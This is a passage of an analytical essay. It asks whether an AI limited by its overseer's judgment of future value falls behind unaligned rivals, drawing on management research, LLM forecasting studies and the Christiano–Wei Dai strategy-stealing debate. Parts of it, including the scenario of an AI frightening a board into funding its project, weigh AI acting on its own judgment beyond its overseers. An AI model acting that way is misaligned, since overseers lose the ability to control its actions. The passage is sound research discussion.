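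Suppose the AI has persuaded its overseer that a technology will be decisive. It costs 10 now and will return 100 in ten years. The overseer discounts future returns by 5% a year, so the return is worth about 61 today and the project looks excellent. But the overseer needs money from a board whose members discount by 30% a year, perhaps because they expect to have left by then. To them the return is worth about 7, which is less than the cost, so they refuse even if they accept every number in the AI's forecast.

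In this situation the AI is limited by the lowest valuation among the people who can cut off funding, which may be far below its overseer's. A slow project also needs repeated approval. If the board reviews the budget every year and renews it nine times out of ten, the project has about a 35% chance of surviving ten reviews. Better advice to the overseer doesn't change this unless the overseer can use it to persuade the board.

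The disk drive newcomers suggest one way around the problem. They found a niche market that would buy small drives while the drives were still too limited for everyone else, so they didn't need investors who cared only about the distant future. An AI could look for a customer who would pay for a partial version of the technology in year two or three, which would give the board evidence of demand. This wouldn't work for some projects, such as power stations, that are of no use until they are finished.

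An AI that wants funding would find it easier to frighten the board by emphasizing that a rival will have the technology first, which may well be true. But Gilbert's findings on newspapers suggest that the board would then fund the project with tighter control from the top and less room to experiment, which would be a poor way to develop something unfamiliar. König and colleagues' results suggest that if the warning sounded hopeless enough, the board might not fund the project at all. The overseer would do better to tell the board what it can still do about the rival and what it might gain, and to protect the project from the usual routines, for instance with a separate budget.

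The board might be right to refuse, as some of the established firms were. But a company that loses a market can close the business and return the money to its shareholders, who can invest in whoever won. *MIT Sloan Management Review*'s article recommends planning this kind of organized retreat when an industry stops being attractive. People competing with unaligned AIs for influence over the future can't close down and invest in the winner, so a board couldn't use the same reasoning to justify protecting this year's income.

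## Whether the errors lean toward acquiring too little

An overseer can make the wrong decision half the time and still acquire the right number of resources. Suppose 100 resources are on sale for 10 each, and fifty are worth 14 and fifty are worth 6. Each of the overseer's estimates is either 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal chance, and the overseer buys anything that seems to be worth more than 10. A resource worth 14 seems to be worth 19 or 9, and one worth 6 seems to be worth 11 or 1, so on average the overseer buys 25 of each. Fifty is the right number of purchases, but the gains and losses cancel out, whereas perfect judgment would have earned 200.

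Premise 2 is that overseers undervalue resources that take years to pay off, so it holds only if their errors lean toward undervaluing them. Suppose the overseer also undervalues everything by 30%. The table compares this overseer with one who makes errors but has no bias.

| Good resources among the 100 | Overseer's mistakes | Should buy | Buys | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Error only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
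| 50 | Error and a 30% discount | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | Error only | 10 | 50 | −160 |
| 90 | Error only | 90 | 50 | 160 |

The discount halves purchases but raises the gain from 0 to 100, because the overseer no longer buys bad resources it mistook for good ones. So an overseer with unreliable estimates has a good reason to buy less. The last two rows show that missed opportunities don't prove bias either, because an unbiased overseer who makes errors will buy too few resources when most are worth having and too many when few are.

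### Learning that favors the near and familiar

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, give reasons to expect errors to lean toward acquiring too little. They argue that organizations learning from experience tend to overlook distant times, distant places and failures. A firm gets better at whatever it does often, and so does it more often. New methods then look worse, partly because the firm hasn't practiced them. Each decision to stay with the old method is sensible, but the firm can end up in what Levinthal and March call a success trap, unable to do anything else well. Ford became so specialized in making the Model T cheaply that it had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A.

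Knowledge is especially easy to neglect. By the time a firm needs it, it is often too late to acquire, and before then nobody can say exactly which knowledge the firm will need. Firms also have a reason to let others experiment, because they can copy what succeeds without bearing the losses from failed experiments. If every firm waits, nobody explores. In the example of the hundred equal parties, all 99 human groups could miss the same resource this way, even if each made a reasonable choice.

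### Options that disappoint early

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes how repeating what worked and avoiding what didn't creates a bias against risky and novel options. The paper calls this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but won't jump on a cold one either. People who overrate an option keep trying it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it stop trying it and never find out.

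Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias appears even if people only try the option less often. In business terms, the main example is a firm that runs two pilot projects of a new kind. Such projects earn 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two pilots average more than 0, the firm runs ten more projects. Otherwise, it runs only one more. It then averages all the results.

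If the pilots average +1, the firm runs ten more projects, which will probably pull the average down to about 2/12, or 0.17. If the pilots average −1, the firm runs only one more, which will probably leave the average at −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the firm corrects much more of its mistake after a good one. Across many such firms, the average belief is −0.141, and 58.7% of firms end up with a belief below the true value of 0.

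For k pilots, h further projects after a good start and l after a bad one, the average belief is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the results. The bias is proportional to σ, so it is five times as large for projects whose results vary five times as much. It disappears if h equals l, and it reverses if the firm runs more projects after a bad start than after a good one.

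Unlike a plain average, a Bayesian learner accounts for how little evidence a small sample provides, and has no bias on average. But Denrell proved that if the payoffs and the prior both follow normal distributions, more than half of Bayesian learners still end up with beliefs below the prior average, balanced by a minority with high estimates. This is less worrying for humanity as a whole than for any one overseer, because a few groups that keep going may be enough. It is more worrying if everyone learns from the same well-known failure instead of from their own pilots. The result doesn't depend on human psychology, so an AI that learned from its own trials in the same way would have the same tendency.

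Overseers are particularly likely to undervalue resources that take practice to use well. Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, compare options that have the same expected value but change in opposite directions with practice. They show that even a rational learner who looks ahead and explores optimally will learn to favor options that start well and get worse, rather than options that improve. An overseer who approves a pilot of a difficult technology may therefore end up thinking less of it than one who has only read about it.

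People can reduce the bias by reacting more slowly to results, but Denrell and March point out that they will then also stay longer with options that really are bad. *Cautious Exploitation* examines this trade-off with a computer model of an organization choosing among many options with uncertain payoffs. The organization did well in a wide range of settings if it changed its beliefs slowly and almost always chose the option it thought best. One bad result wasn't enough to make it give up on a good option. Deliberate exploration was more useful when a good option was hard to find but easy to recognize, as in Edison's search for a lightbulb filament. So an overseer who rarely tries new things may be following a good policy.

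Experiments differ on how strong the hot stove effect is. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The students chose the better button only 22% of the time. Some of this probably came from relying on small samples, since someone who tries the better button five times has a 59% chance of never getting the 32 points.

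In another of Fujikawa's problems, the better button paid 4 points 80% of the time. The two explanations predict opposite choices here, because a small sample makes the button look good while the hot stove effect puts people off it after a zero. The students chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment that had suggested the hot stove effect was weak. Researchers can remove the effect by showing people what the other button would have paid. Overseers sometimes get similar information by watching a rival use a technology they rejected, but if the technology takes ten years to build, they have to wait that long for the information.

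Real companies also provide evidence. Dittmar and Duchin (2016), in *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, tracked the careers of more than 9,000 managers. Firms invested less, borrowed less and held more cash when their chief executives had been through financial distress, including at other companies. The effect was stronger when the experience was recent. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, found that chief executives who started their careers in a recession spent less on equipment and research. These findings show that bad experiences make managers cautious, but cautious managers may be investing the right amount while the others invest too much.

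### Cases where people explore too much

In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) found that people explored too little when trying new options paid off on average and too much when it didn't. Twenty students each played two games of 100 turns on a grid of 144 unmarked keys. Pressing a key for the first time brought a gain or a loss, and pressing it again brought nothing. In the "Rare Treasures" game, a new key lost 1 shekel 90% of the time and won 10 shekels otherwise, so trying new keys paid off on average. In the "Rare Disasters" game, a new key won 1 shekel 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, so the best strategy was to stop trying new keys.

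In the last 20 turns, the students tried new keys 31% of the time in the game where exploring was worthwhile and 69% of the time in the game where it wasn't. Fifteen of the twenty students explored more in the game where it wasn't worthwhile. Random mistakes would have moved both figures toward 50% without reversing their order. The students seem to have responded to what usually happened and given too little weight to the rare event. Trying a new key gained or lost them only 0.1 shekels on average, so mistakes cost little. The students also had nobody to advise them.

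Organizations can also explore too much. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which a firm drops each new idea when it disappoints and moves on to another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have learned to use them, so the firm never profits from what it tries. An overseer in this trap might start work on many slow technologies without finishing any of them.

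Promotion adds a bias toward optimism. Suppose a thousand managers each run three projects with even odds of success. By luck alone, about 125 will succeed all three times, and a firm that promotes them gets leaders who have never had a project fail. Levinthal and March argue that such leaders underestimate risks and overestimate their control over events. This confidence makes them likely to spend too much on things that resemble their past successes, as Smith Corona's managers did with their brand.

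### Hurdle rates and quarterly earnings

Most large companies fund a project only if it promises at least a set yearly return, called the hurdle rate. In textbooks this rate equals the cost of capital, the return that the company's lenders and shareholders expect. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) draws on 7,000 figures from transcripts of companies' calls with analysts, covering 3,000 firms in 20 countries. Hurdle rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. In the United States, the gap between firms' hurdle rates and their own estimates of their cost of capital grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides from the same research, gives the example of the software company Intuit, which told analysts in 2014 that it required a 15% return although its cost of capital was about 9% or 9.5%.

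The table shows what a payoff of 100 is worth today at three rates.

| Years until payoff | At 9% | At 12% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| 5 | 65 | 57 | 50 |
| 10 | 42 | 32 | 25 |
| 15 | 27 | 18 | 12 |

The gap hardly matters for next year's payoff but matters a lot for distant ones. A company that uses a 12% discount rate when its capital costs 9% undervalues a payoff 13 years away by 30%, as the biased overseer did in the opening example. If the gap is 5 points, the company undervalues a payoff only about eight years away by the same 30%.

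Gormsen and Huber calculate that by 2019, US investment had fallen short of a standard model's prediction by 20% of the country's capital stock. Adjusting the model for the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital removes most of the shortfall. The gap may have causes other than poor judgment about the future. Most firms change their hurdle rates less than once every five years, so the gap widened as capital became cheaper. It is also larger at firms that face little competition, which can profit from investing less, and at firms with risky projects or limited funds. Some managers may set a high rate because they expect proposals to be too optimistic, and the rate then works like the profitable discount in the opening example. Whatever the reason, a high rate applied to every project lowers the calculated value of slow-paying projects the most.

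Managers also face pressure to report good earnings every quarter. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004). Of those surveyed, 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), the same researchers concluded that companies trying to hit earnings targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time. The survey is better evidence of bias than the hurdle rates are, because the executives knew they were giving up value. But they answered to investors who punished any missed target, so many of them had trouble with funding rather than foresight. An overseer without such investors might behave differently.

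### Profits, fiber and computing power

The economist Steven Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented*, found little sign of damage from short-termism in American corporate profits, company valuations, or the returns on venture capital and private equity. If the critics were right, the damage should have appeared by now, because they have been making the charge for decades. In the early 1980s, according to an article from the University of Chicago's Booth business school, Robert Hayes and William Abernathy criticized firms for serving existing markets instead of creating new ones. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* also reports that corporate research spending and share prices relative to earnings had both reached record highs, so investors seemed willing to pay for distant growth.

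These findings count against the idea that companies broadly neglect the future. They are weaker evidence against milder underinvestment, because a company that accepts only its most profitable projects will report excellent returns. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with higher hurdle rates earned higher returns on their later projects. If such a firm turns down a project that returns 11% when its capital costs 9%, its average return may rise, even though the project would have made its shareholders better off.

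Profit is also a poor guide to success in a contest with few winners. Suppose a hundred competitors each draw a result from the same normal distribution and only the best survives, so each has a 1% chance. If one of them raises its average by half a standard deviation but halves the variation in its results, its chance falls below 0.1%. Levinthal and March use a model of this kind to argue that learning can hurt a competitor by making it more reliable. A cautious overseer might therefore earn good returns for years and still lose to a rival whose risky bet succeeded.

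Whole industries sometimes acquire too much. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed, because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Prices collapsed, and several of the biggest builders went bankrupt. Traffic eventually grew, but by then other companies had bought much of the cable cheaply. The builders were right that the cable would be valuable but wrong about when. An overseer with no interest in fiber would have done better.

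AI companies are now committing to pay very large sums for computing power in future years. Nobody knows yet whether this is too much, but it counts against the idea that people always hesitate to pay for distant returns. Every AI developer already knows that computing power matters, though, so these commitments are little evidence of whether people recognize less obvious resources in time.

### The rejections nobody remembers

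Business writers choose famous cases because the companies failed, which makes managers look worse than they are. Suppose a group of managers considers 1,000 proposed technologies, 20 of which will turn out to be decisive. The managers fund 100 proposals, including 12 of the decisive ones. They therefore fund 60% of the decisive technologies but only 9% of the others, which is impressive judgment. Of the 900 proposals they reject, 8 are decisive, and decades later people write case studies about those 8 and have forgotten the 892 correct rejections.

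Whether the managers acquired too little depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose each proposal costs 10 and each of the 8 decisive technologies they missed is worth 500. Funding all 900 rejected proposals would then have cost 9,000 and brought in 4,000, so the managers were right to be selective. If each decisive technology is worth 2,000, the same spending would have brought in 16,000, and they should have funded everything. To judge whether they acquired too little, one would need to know the payoffs and whether anyone could have picked out the 8 beforehand, as well as the number missed.

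Levinthal and March note that people inside companies also distort successes, describing successful experiments as if they had been bound to work and leaving out the many ways they could have failed. Someone who learns from such stories will think that recognizing a decisive technology is easier than it is, and will be too harsh on those who missed one.

The record leaves out some missed opportunities as well. We know that Polaroid was late with digital cameras because other companies sold them. If every company had rejected the idea, there would probably be no case study. So business history has few examples of the blind spots that matter most here, those that nearly everyone shares. Overbuilding is easier to see because it leaves unused cables and bankruptcies.

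Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researcher sets the payoffs in advance. Outside the laboratory, a fair test has to include the options people rejected and record their judgments before anyone knows the result, as forecasting contests do.

### Resources that overseers probably undervalue

The case for a bias toward acquiring too little is strongest for resources that disappoint at first, improve with practice and only occasionally prove very valuable. Technologies that take a long time to develop often fit this description. Early prototypes work badly, most attempts fail, and a high hurdle rate makes the distant payoff look small. An overseer who has already funded one failed attempt is probably the most likely to underrate the next.

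Safeguards such as a second supplier or a cash reserve are also easy to undervalue. They cost a little in most years and are worth a lot in a rare bad one, much like the new keys in the Rare Treasures game. People who have never been through a disaster are likely to buy too few of them. Dittmar and Duchin found that chief executives who had been through financial distress held more cash than others.

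Reputations are harder to classify. A new reputation takes years to build and adds little to this quarter's earnings, so an overseer under pressure may neglect it. But leaders with an established reputation have seen it help many times and may expect too much of it.

Strategic locations usually have a market price, which protects an overseer from the worst mistakes unless nobody has tried the location's best use. For resources that every competitor already wants, such as computing power in 2026, overseers are at least as likely to overpay as to buy too little.

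## Whether AI judges future value better than its overseers

Limiting an AI to its overseer's judgment loses value only where the AI would have judged better. Suppose an AI wants to buy ten resources at 10 each. It expects each to be worth 40, but its overseer expects them all to be worth nothing, so the AI buys none. The limit misses a gain of 30 on each resource that turns out to be worth 40, and avoids a loss of 10 on each that turns out to be worth nothing. The overseer is therefore 20 better off with the limit if the AI was right about two of the ten, but 20 worse off if it was right about three.

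With payoffs this lopsided, an AI can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. Whether it is depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with its overseer. That may be less often than its general record suggests, because the resources it rates far above its overseer's estimate will include the AI's worst overestimates.

### The venture tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people with 19 language models at predicting which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that inventors hope to make. The people and models made their predictions over three days from October 31, 2025. The campaigns had started after the models' training data ended and were still running, so the results were not available to any model. The researchers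 also put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, omitting the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Each model read two summaries at a time, wrote a short analysis and picked the project it expected to raise more. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29), and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, but each manager judged only three pairs, so the group produced one joint ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

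The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its Spearman rank correlation with the actual one. This is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n projects, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. With five projects, a forecaster who swaps first with second and fourth with fifth scores 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Swapping only first and last scores 1 − 192/120 = −0.6, because squaring the differences gives large errors more weight.

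The last column of the table shows the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects, divided by the money raised by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers jointly | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

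(The paper's introduction puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but its results section gives 67%, which fits the correlation better.)

If Gemini and the best investor disagreed on 30% of the pairs, Gemini must have been right on 21% of all pairs and the investor on 9% to produce the 12-point gap. An AI that deferred to this investor would have been wrong in seven out of ten disagreements.

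The figure of 0.74 somewhat overstates AI's foresight, because Gemini was the best of 19 models and nobody knew beforehand which would win. The average model scored 0.51, still above the best of the three investors. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and that investor could be chance (p = 0.063), though the gap between Gemini and the managers almost certainly isn't (p = 0.001). General ability did not reliably predict foresight. Claude models came near the bottom of the AI group despite strong results on other tests, and some small models beat larger ones from the same family. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, the correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again did well.

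The share of all the money that went to each forecaster's top five picks gives a different result. This measure is closer to what an overseer needs when a few resources matter far more than the rest. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money. Any forecaster with both in the top five captured at least 78%, and nobody who missed either could have captured more than about 66%. The managers jointly picked both, so they did about as well as the best models at finding the projects that mattered most. Two projects are too few to show that they would do so again.

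### Why adding a person didn't help

Csaszar and colleagues formed the tournament's human-AI teams after collecting all the predictions, so the members never worked together. For each pair, the researchers put the two forecasters' scores on the same scale, added them and ranked the projects again. Gemini combined with the best investor scored 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74 alone. The only pair that beat Gemini alone was Gemini with another model, GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that small improvement could be luck.

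A standard formula roughly explains why the team did worse than Gemini alone. If two forecasters' scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and c with each other, their average has a correlation of (r₁ + r₂)/√(2 + 2c) with the outcome. With Gemini at 0.74 and the investor at 0.45, the average beats Gemini only if c is below about 0.29. The team's 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, so the investor's scores mostly repeated information already in Gemini's and added separate errors. At that correlation, even the best possible weighting would have given the investor's scores almost no weight.

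The researchers call this an augmentation trap. In *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar told Smelser (2026), "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." An overseer-limited AI defers to the human more than averaging would, because it has to use the overseer's valuation whenever that is lower. The tournament did not test people who see an AI's reasoning before they decide, but other experiments have.

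### From weeks to years

Kickstarter backers decide within weeks, mostly from a page like the one the models read in summary. Language models have also learned from a great deal of writing about what people like to buy. The success of a technology that takes ten years depends, among other things, on how competitors respond and whether the owner can build it. Csaszar and colleagues note that they did not test either factor, or longer time horizons. The managers also spent only about five minutes on each pair, and an overseer facing a ten-year decision would presumably take longer.

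Business simulations come closer to the slow-technology problem. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models run an imaginary battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, 80% of revenue comes from ordinary batteries and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer way of storing energy. Each year the model sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around year four, foreign competition pushes down sales of ordinary batteries. Supercapacitors can then grow very fast, but only if the firm has funded them for several years. A single early investment almost never pays off.

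Models released in early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played the same simulation. Later and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than that average. They earned high profits from ordinary batteries but invested too little in supercapacitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse than the students despite winning the Kickstarter tournament, so a model can be excellent at picking products that people will pay for now but still prepare a firm poorly for year eight.

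This may reflect the models' goals as well as their foresight. The simulation's instructions don't specify whether to maximize profit, revenue or growth. Allen and McDonald rescaled total profit, total revenue and final-year supercapacitor revenue to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. By that measure, a firm with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.5 and ranks below a firm with 0.7 on all three, even though the first firm made more profit. A model that took profit to be the goal may have predicted the supercapacitor boom and decided not to pursue it. An overseer could correct that by stating the goal clearly, but that would not help a model that failed to predict the boom.

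The simulation, which Christensen helped write, also assumes his theory of disruptive innovation, so a player who neglects the new technology loses. In a real industry, that technology might have flopped. Experts who checked the theory against its own examples found that it fitted few of them.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

A slow technology usually starts as a research proposal, and AI has a weaker record at judging those. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

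The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. Most models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The gap is hard to interpret because the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have worked. An AI that recognized promise every expert had missed in a proposal would lose a point, so *TASTE* cannot show that an AI judges better than its overseers. The experts also agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals or removed doubtful cases. One reader of *TASTE* on the website LessWrong estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and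 complained that the models had used little computation and no web search. Both the experts and the models might do better with more time and resources.

If AI does see opportunities that experts miss, its most unusual ideas should include some good ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared these with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the AI ones trailed the human ones most on chance of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst. This is evidence against AI seeing what experts miss, although experts might also mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar, as Polaroid's managers did with a camera that used no film.

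Tests that score research by its results avoid this problem, and the results of the newest one favor AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each contestant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code, so programming skill made little difference. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to get equally good results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months.

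These experiments gave quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. They also chose the problems themselves, so the test does not show whether a model can tell which problem is worth ten years' work. They checked 540 of the models' final solutions for any component not already in the literature and found none. They found none in the human experts' solutions either, so the comparison gives no reason to think the experts were more inventive.

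### Can past data reveal new value?

Management scholars disagree about whether AI could judge unfamiliar resources well even in principle. Csaszar and colleagues describe the case that it could. A model is trained on far more text than any manager has read, can combine many weak clues, and gives much the same answer when asked again. Consistency alone can make judgments much more accurate. Suppose a consistent judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. A second judge weighs every clue in the same way, but random day-to-day changes cause as much variation in the scores as the clues do. The second judge's correlation is then 0.6/√2, or about 0.42.

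Critics reply that the most valuable strategies don't follow from existing clues. Felin and Holweg, whom Allen and McDonald quote, describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative" and argue that people can reason toward things that have never existed. On this view, someone has to work out a causal theory of why a new resource would be valuable before any data could support it. For example, past sales could show only what the disused mine shaft was worth as storage. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that early language models evaluated business plans about as well as investors did, but acknowledged the worry that models trained on past writing will favor conventional strategies. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, likewise expects models to excel at tasks that depend on well-established, widely available knowledge.

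Critics also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody knows the possible outcomes well enough to give them probabilities. Another objection is that good judgment depends on experience that people can't fully put into words, so an AI can't read about it.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, divides strategy into four levels of causal reasoning. The first three are forecasting outcomes such as sales if current trends continue, estimating the effect of a familiar action such as a price cut, and judging whether something that worked in one setting would work in another. Apple did the third when it concluded from its success with phone chips that it should design its own laptop chips. The fourth and highest level is working out what would have to be true for something entirely new to succeed. AI is strongest at forecasting trends, and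 the Kickstarter task was closer to that than to inventing a new business.

The tournament rules out the simplest version of the criticism. Its products did not exist when the models' training ended, so the models could not have remembered how those products fared. But a new product can resemble many old ones, and Csaszar and colleagues accept that their task may not have required much new theory.

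The critics' argument also works better as a warning about AI than as a defense of overseers. Polaroid's managers had a causal theory about film, and Smith Corona's had one about their brand. People's ability to form theories about the future helps only if the theories are right, and firms can keep wrong ones for decades. For the argument about overseer-limited AI to hold, the AI's theories only have to be wrong less often than the overseer's. No one has compared the two over a long enough period.

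### Slow resources remain untested

Researchers have shown that AI has an advantage when many similar options compete, everyone has the same written information, and the result arrives soon. *TasteVal* extends this finding to choosing experiments, using much newer models. An overseer who insists on personally ranking product ideas or choosing each experiment probably loses accuracy.

AI has shown no such advantage in judging which safety research is worth doing, in proposing unusual research ideas, or in the simulated battery firm, where the leading models of late 2025 did worse than students. The evidence from the simulation is about a year old, so newer models might do better there.

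None of these studies covers the resources in Wei Dai's objection, which were strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take years to develop. Testing ten-year forecasts directly would take ten years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Asking a current model to forecast from 1995 doesn't work either, because its training data includes what happened next. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building realistic simulated markets, but the designers' assumptions about how a market responds to a new technology would largely determine which forecasts turn out to be right.

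Premise 4 assumes that rivals not limited by an overseer's judgment are better at recognizing what will matter. This is now plausible for short-term judgments but still a guess for slow resources. Overseers may find it hard to keep these two cases separate. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organizations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. An overseer who has seen an AI judge a hundred products correctly in a row will be inclined to trust it about a power station, though that record is little evidence of how well it judges power stations.

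## Whether the AI could simply gather what its rivals gather

An AI limited by its overseer's judgment doesn't need to recognize valuable resources as early as its rivals do if it can gather what they gather. When Wei Dai asked what happens if the overseer fails to notice a valuable resource, Christiano gave several answers in the same comment thread. The AI could learn from an overseer who has enough AI help to know what rivals know. The overseer could ask the AI for influence in general, without naming any resource. An overseer who thinks rivals are gathering better resources could want the AI to gather those instead. And an AI that understood nothing about its overseer's wishes could still look for things that help with almost any goal. These answers rest on different assumptions, so if one fails, others may still hold.

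### An overseer who knows what rivals know

Christiano's most ambitious answer is the AI-assisted overseer described earlier, who would know everything that unaligned AIs know about useful resources. Premise 1 would then do no harm, because a cap as high as the rivals' own valuations wouldn't put the AI at a disadvantage.

Christiano envisions the AI using whatever procedure a rival used to find its moves, rather than watching the rival and copying them. Wei Dai objected that the rival's procedure is to plan for a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, and that a corrigible AI has no such goal to plan for. Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is about whether good plans for shaping the distant future translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. He also said that alignment is supposed to provide a procedure as effective as the unaligned AI's.

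This answer describes what a successful method would achieve, but it isn't evidence that any method will succeed. People and assistants may not be able to reach all of a rival's knowledge by asking and answering questions. An unaligned AI trained on millions of simulated markets might recognize a good site without having any argument for it, much as a strong chess player recognizes a good position. A group that splits each question into parts and checks every part might never reach the same judgment.

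Partial success would still help. Suppose rivals spot nine out of ten decisive technologies in time, an unaided overseer spots three, and an assisted overseer spots seven. The assistants have closed two-thirds of the gap, though the overseer still spots two fewer than its rivals.

### Asking for influence in general

An overseer who has never heard of a technology can still want what it would provide. Christiano explained that a short-term preference meant something like wanting to make money while staying in control of the company and its profits, or better still, wanting to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He did not mean wanting to start a car company because cars seem profitable. An AI told to acquire flexible influence could start work on the ten-year technology even though its overseer had never thought of it.

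This reply led Wei Dai to complain that Christiano meant narrow preferences when arguing for safety and broad ones when arguing for competitiveness. In Christiano's earlier writing, a narrow value learner might arrange an appointment for Tuesday. Such an AI is easy to supervise but won't build a power station. Wei Dai urged Christiano to prioritize defining "short-term preferences".

Christiano answered that "narrow" and "short-term" were different ideas and that he had used "narrow" only when discussing value learning. (He soon noticed that his essay on act-based agents had mixed them up, and apologized.) By short-term preferences he usually meant preferences about control, knowledge and acquiring resources. He also said that an AI trained only by narrow value learning probably wouldn't be aligned and competitive in the way the strategy-stealing argument requires.

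That clears up the terms, but it also means the case for safety doesn't automatically carry over. Christiano had argued that even an AI with a crude understanding of its overseer would know not to murder or manipulate. An AI that acquires influence needs to understand its overseer much better. For example, it has to know whether its overseer still controls a company that the overseer no longer understands. Wei Dai added that the AI would have to learn how its overseer would want to reflect, and predict the reflection of the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI still needs to be trying to do the right thing, and thought that if the approach failed, it would mainly be because the AI wasn't.

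An overseer who asks for influence in general doesn't need to recognize each resource, so this answer still works. But the AI then decides what counts as influence and how much of each kind to hold. Christiano suggested that the AI could get into a good position and then ask its overseer what to do, which he preferred to an AI that estimates its overseer's values and pursues them directly. If the AI doesn't ask for ten years, the overseer has to trust its choices until then.

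### Copying a strategy without understanding it

Christiano's third answer requires less of the AI. An overseer who expects rivals' resources to prove more useful will want the AI to gather the same resources. This works well when the resource is easy to identify and buy. If every rival is buying computing power, an overseer can tell the AI to buy some too, without knowing what the rivals want it for.

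Wei Dai's chess example shows a limit to copying what rivals gather. A human player can see the opponent gaining better positions without knowing how to gain them, and a chess engine that takes over every move will play to win, regardless of how the human prefers to win. This is harmless in chess because everyone agrees on the goal, but an overseer who hasn't decided what the influence is for can't give the AI such a goal.

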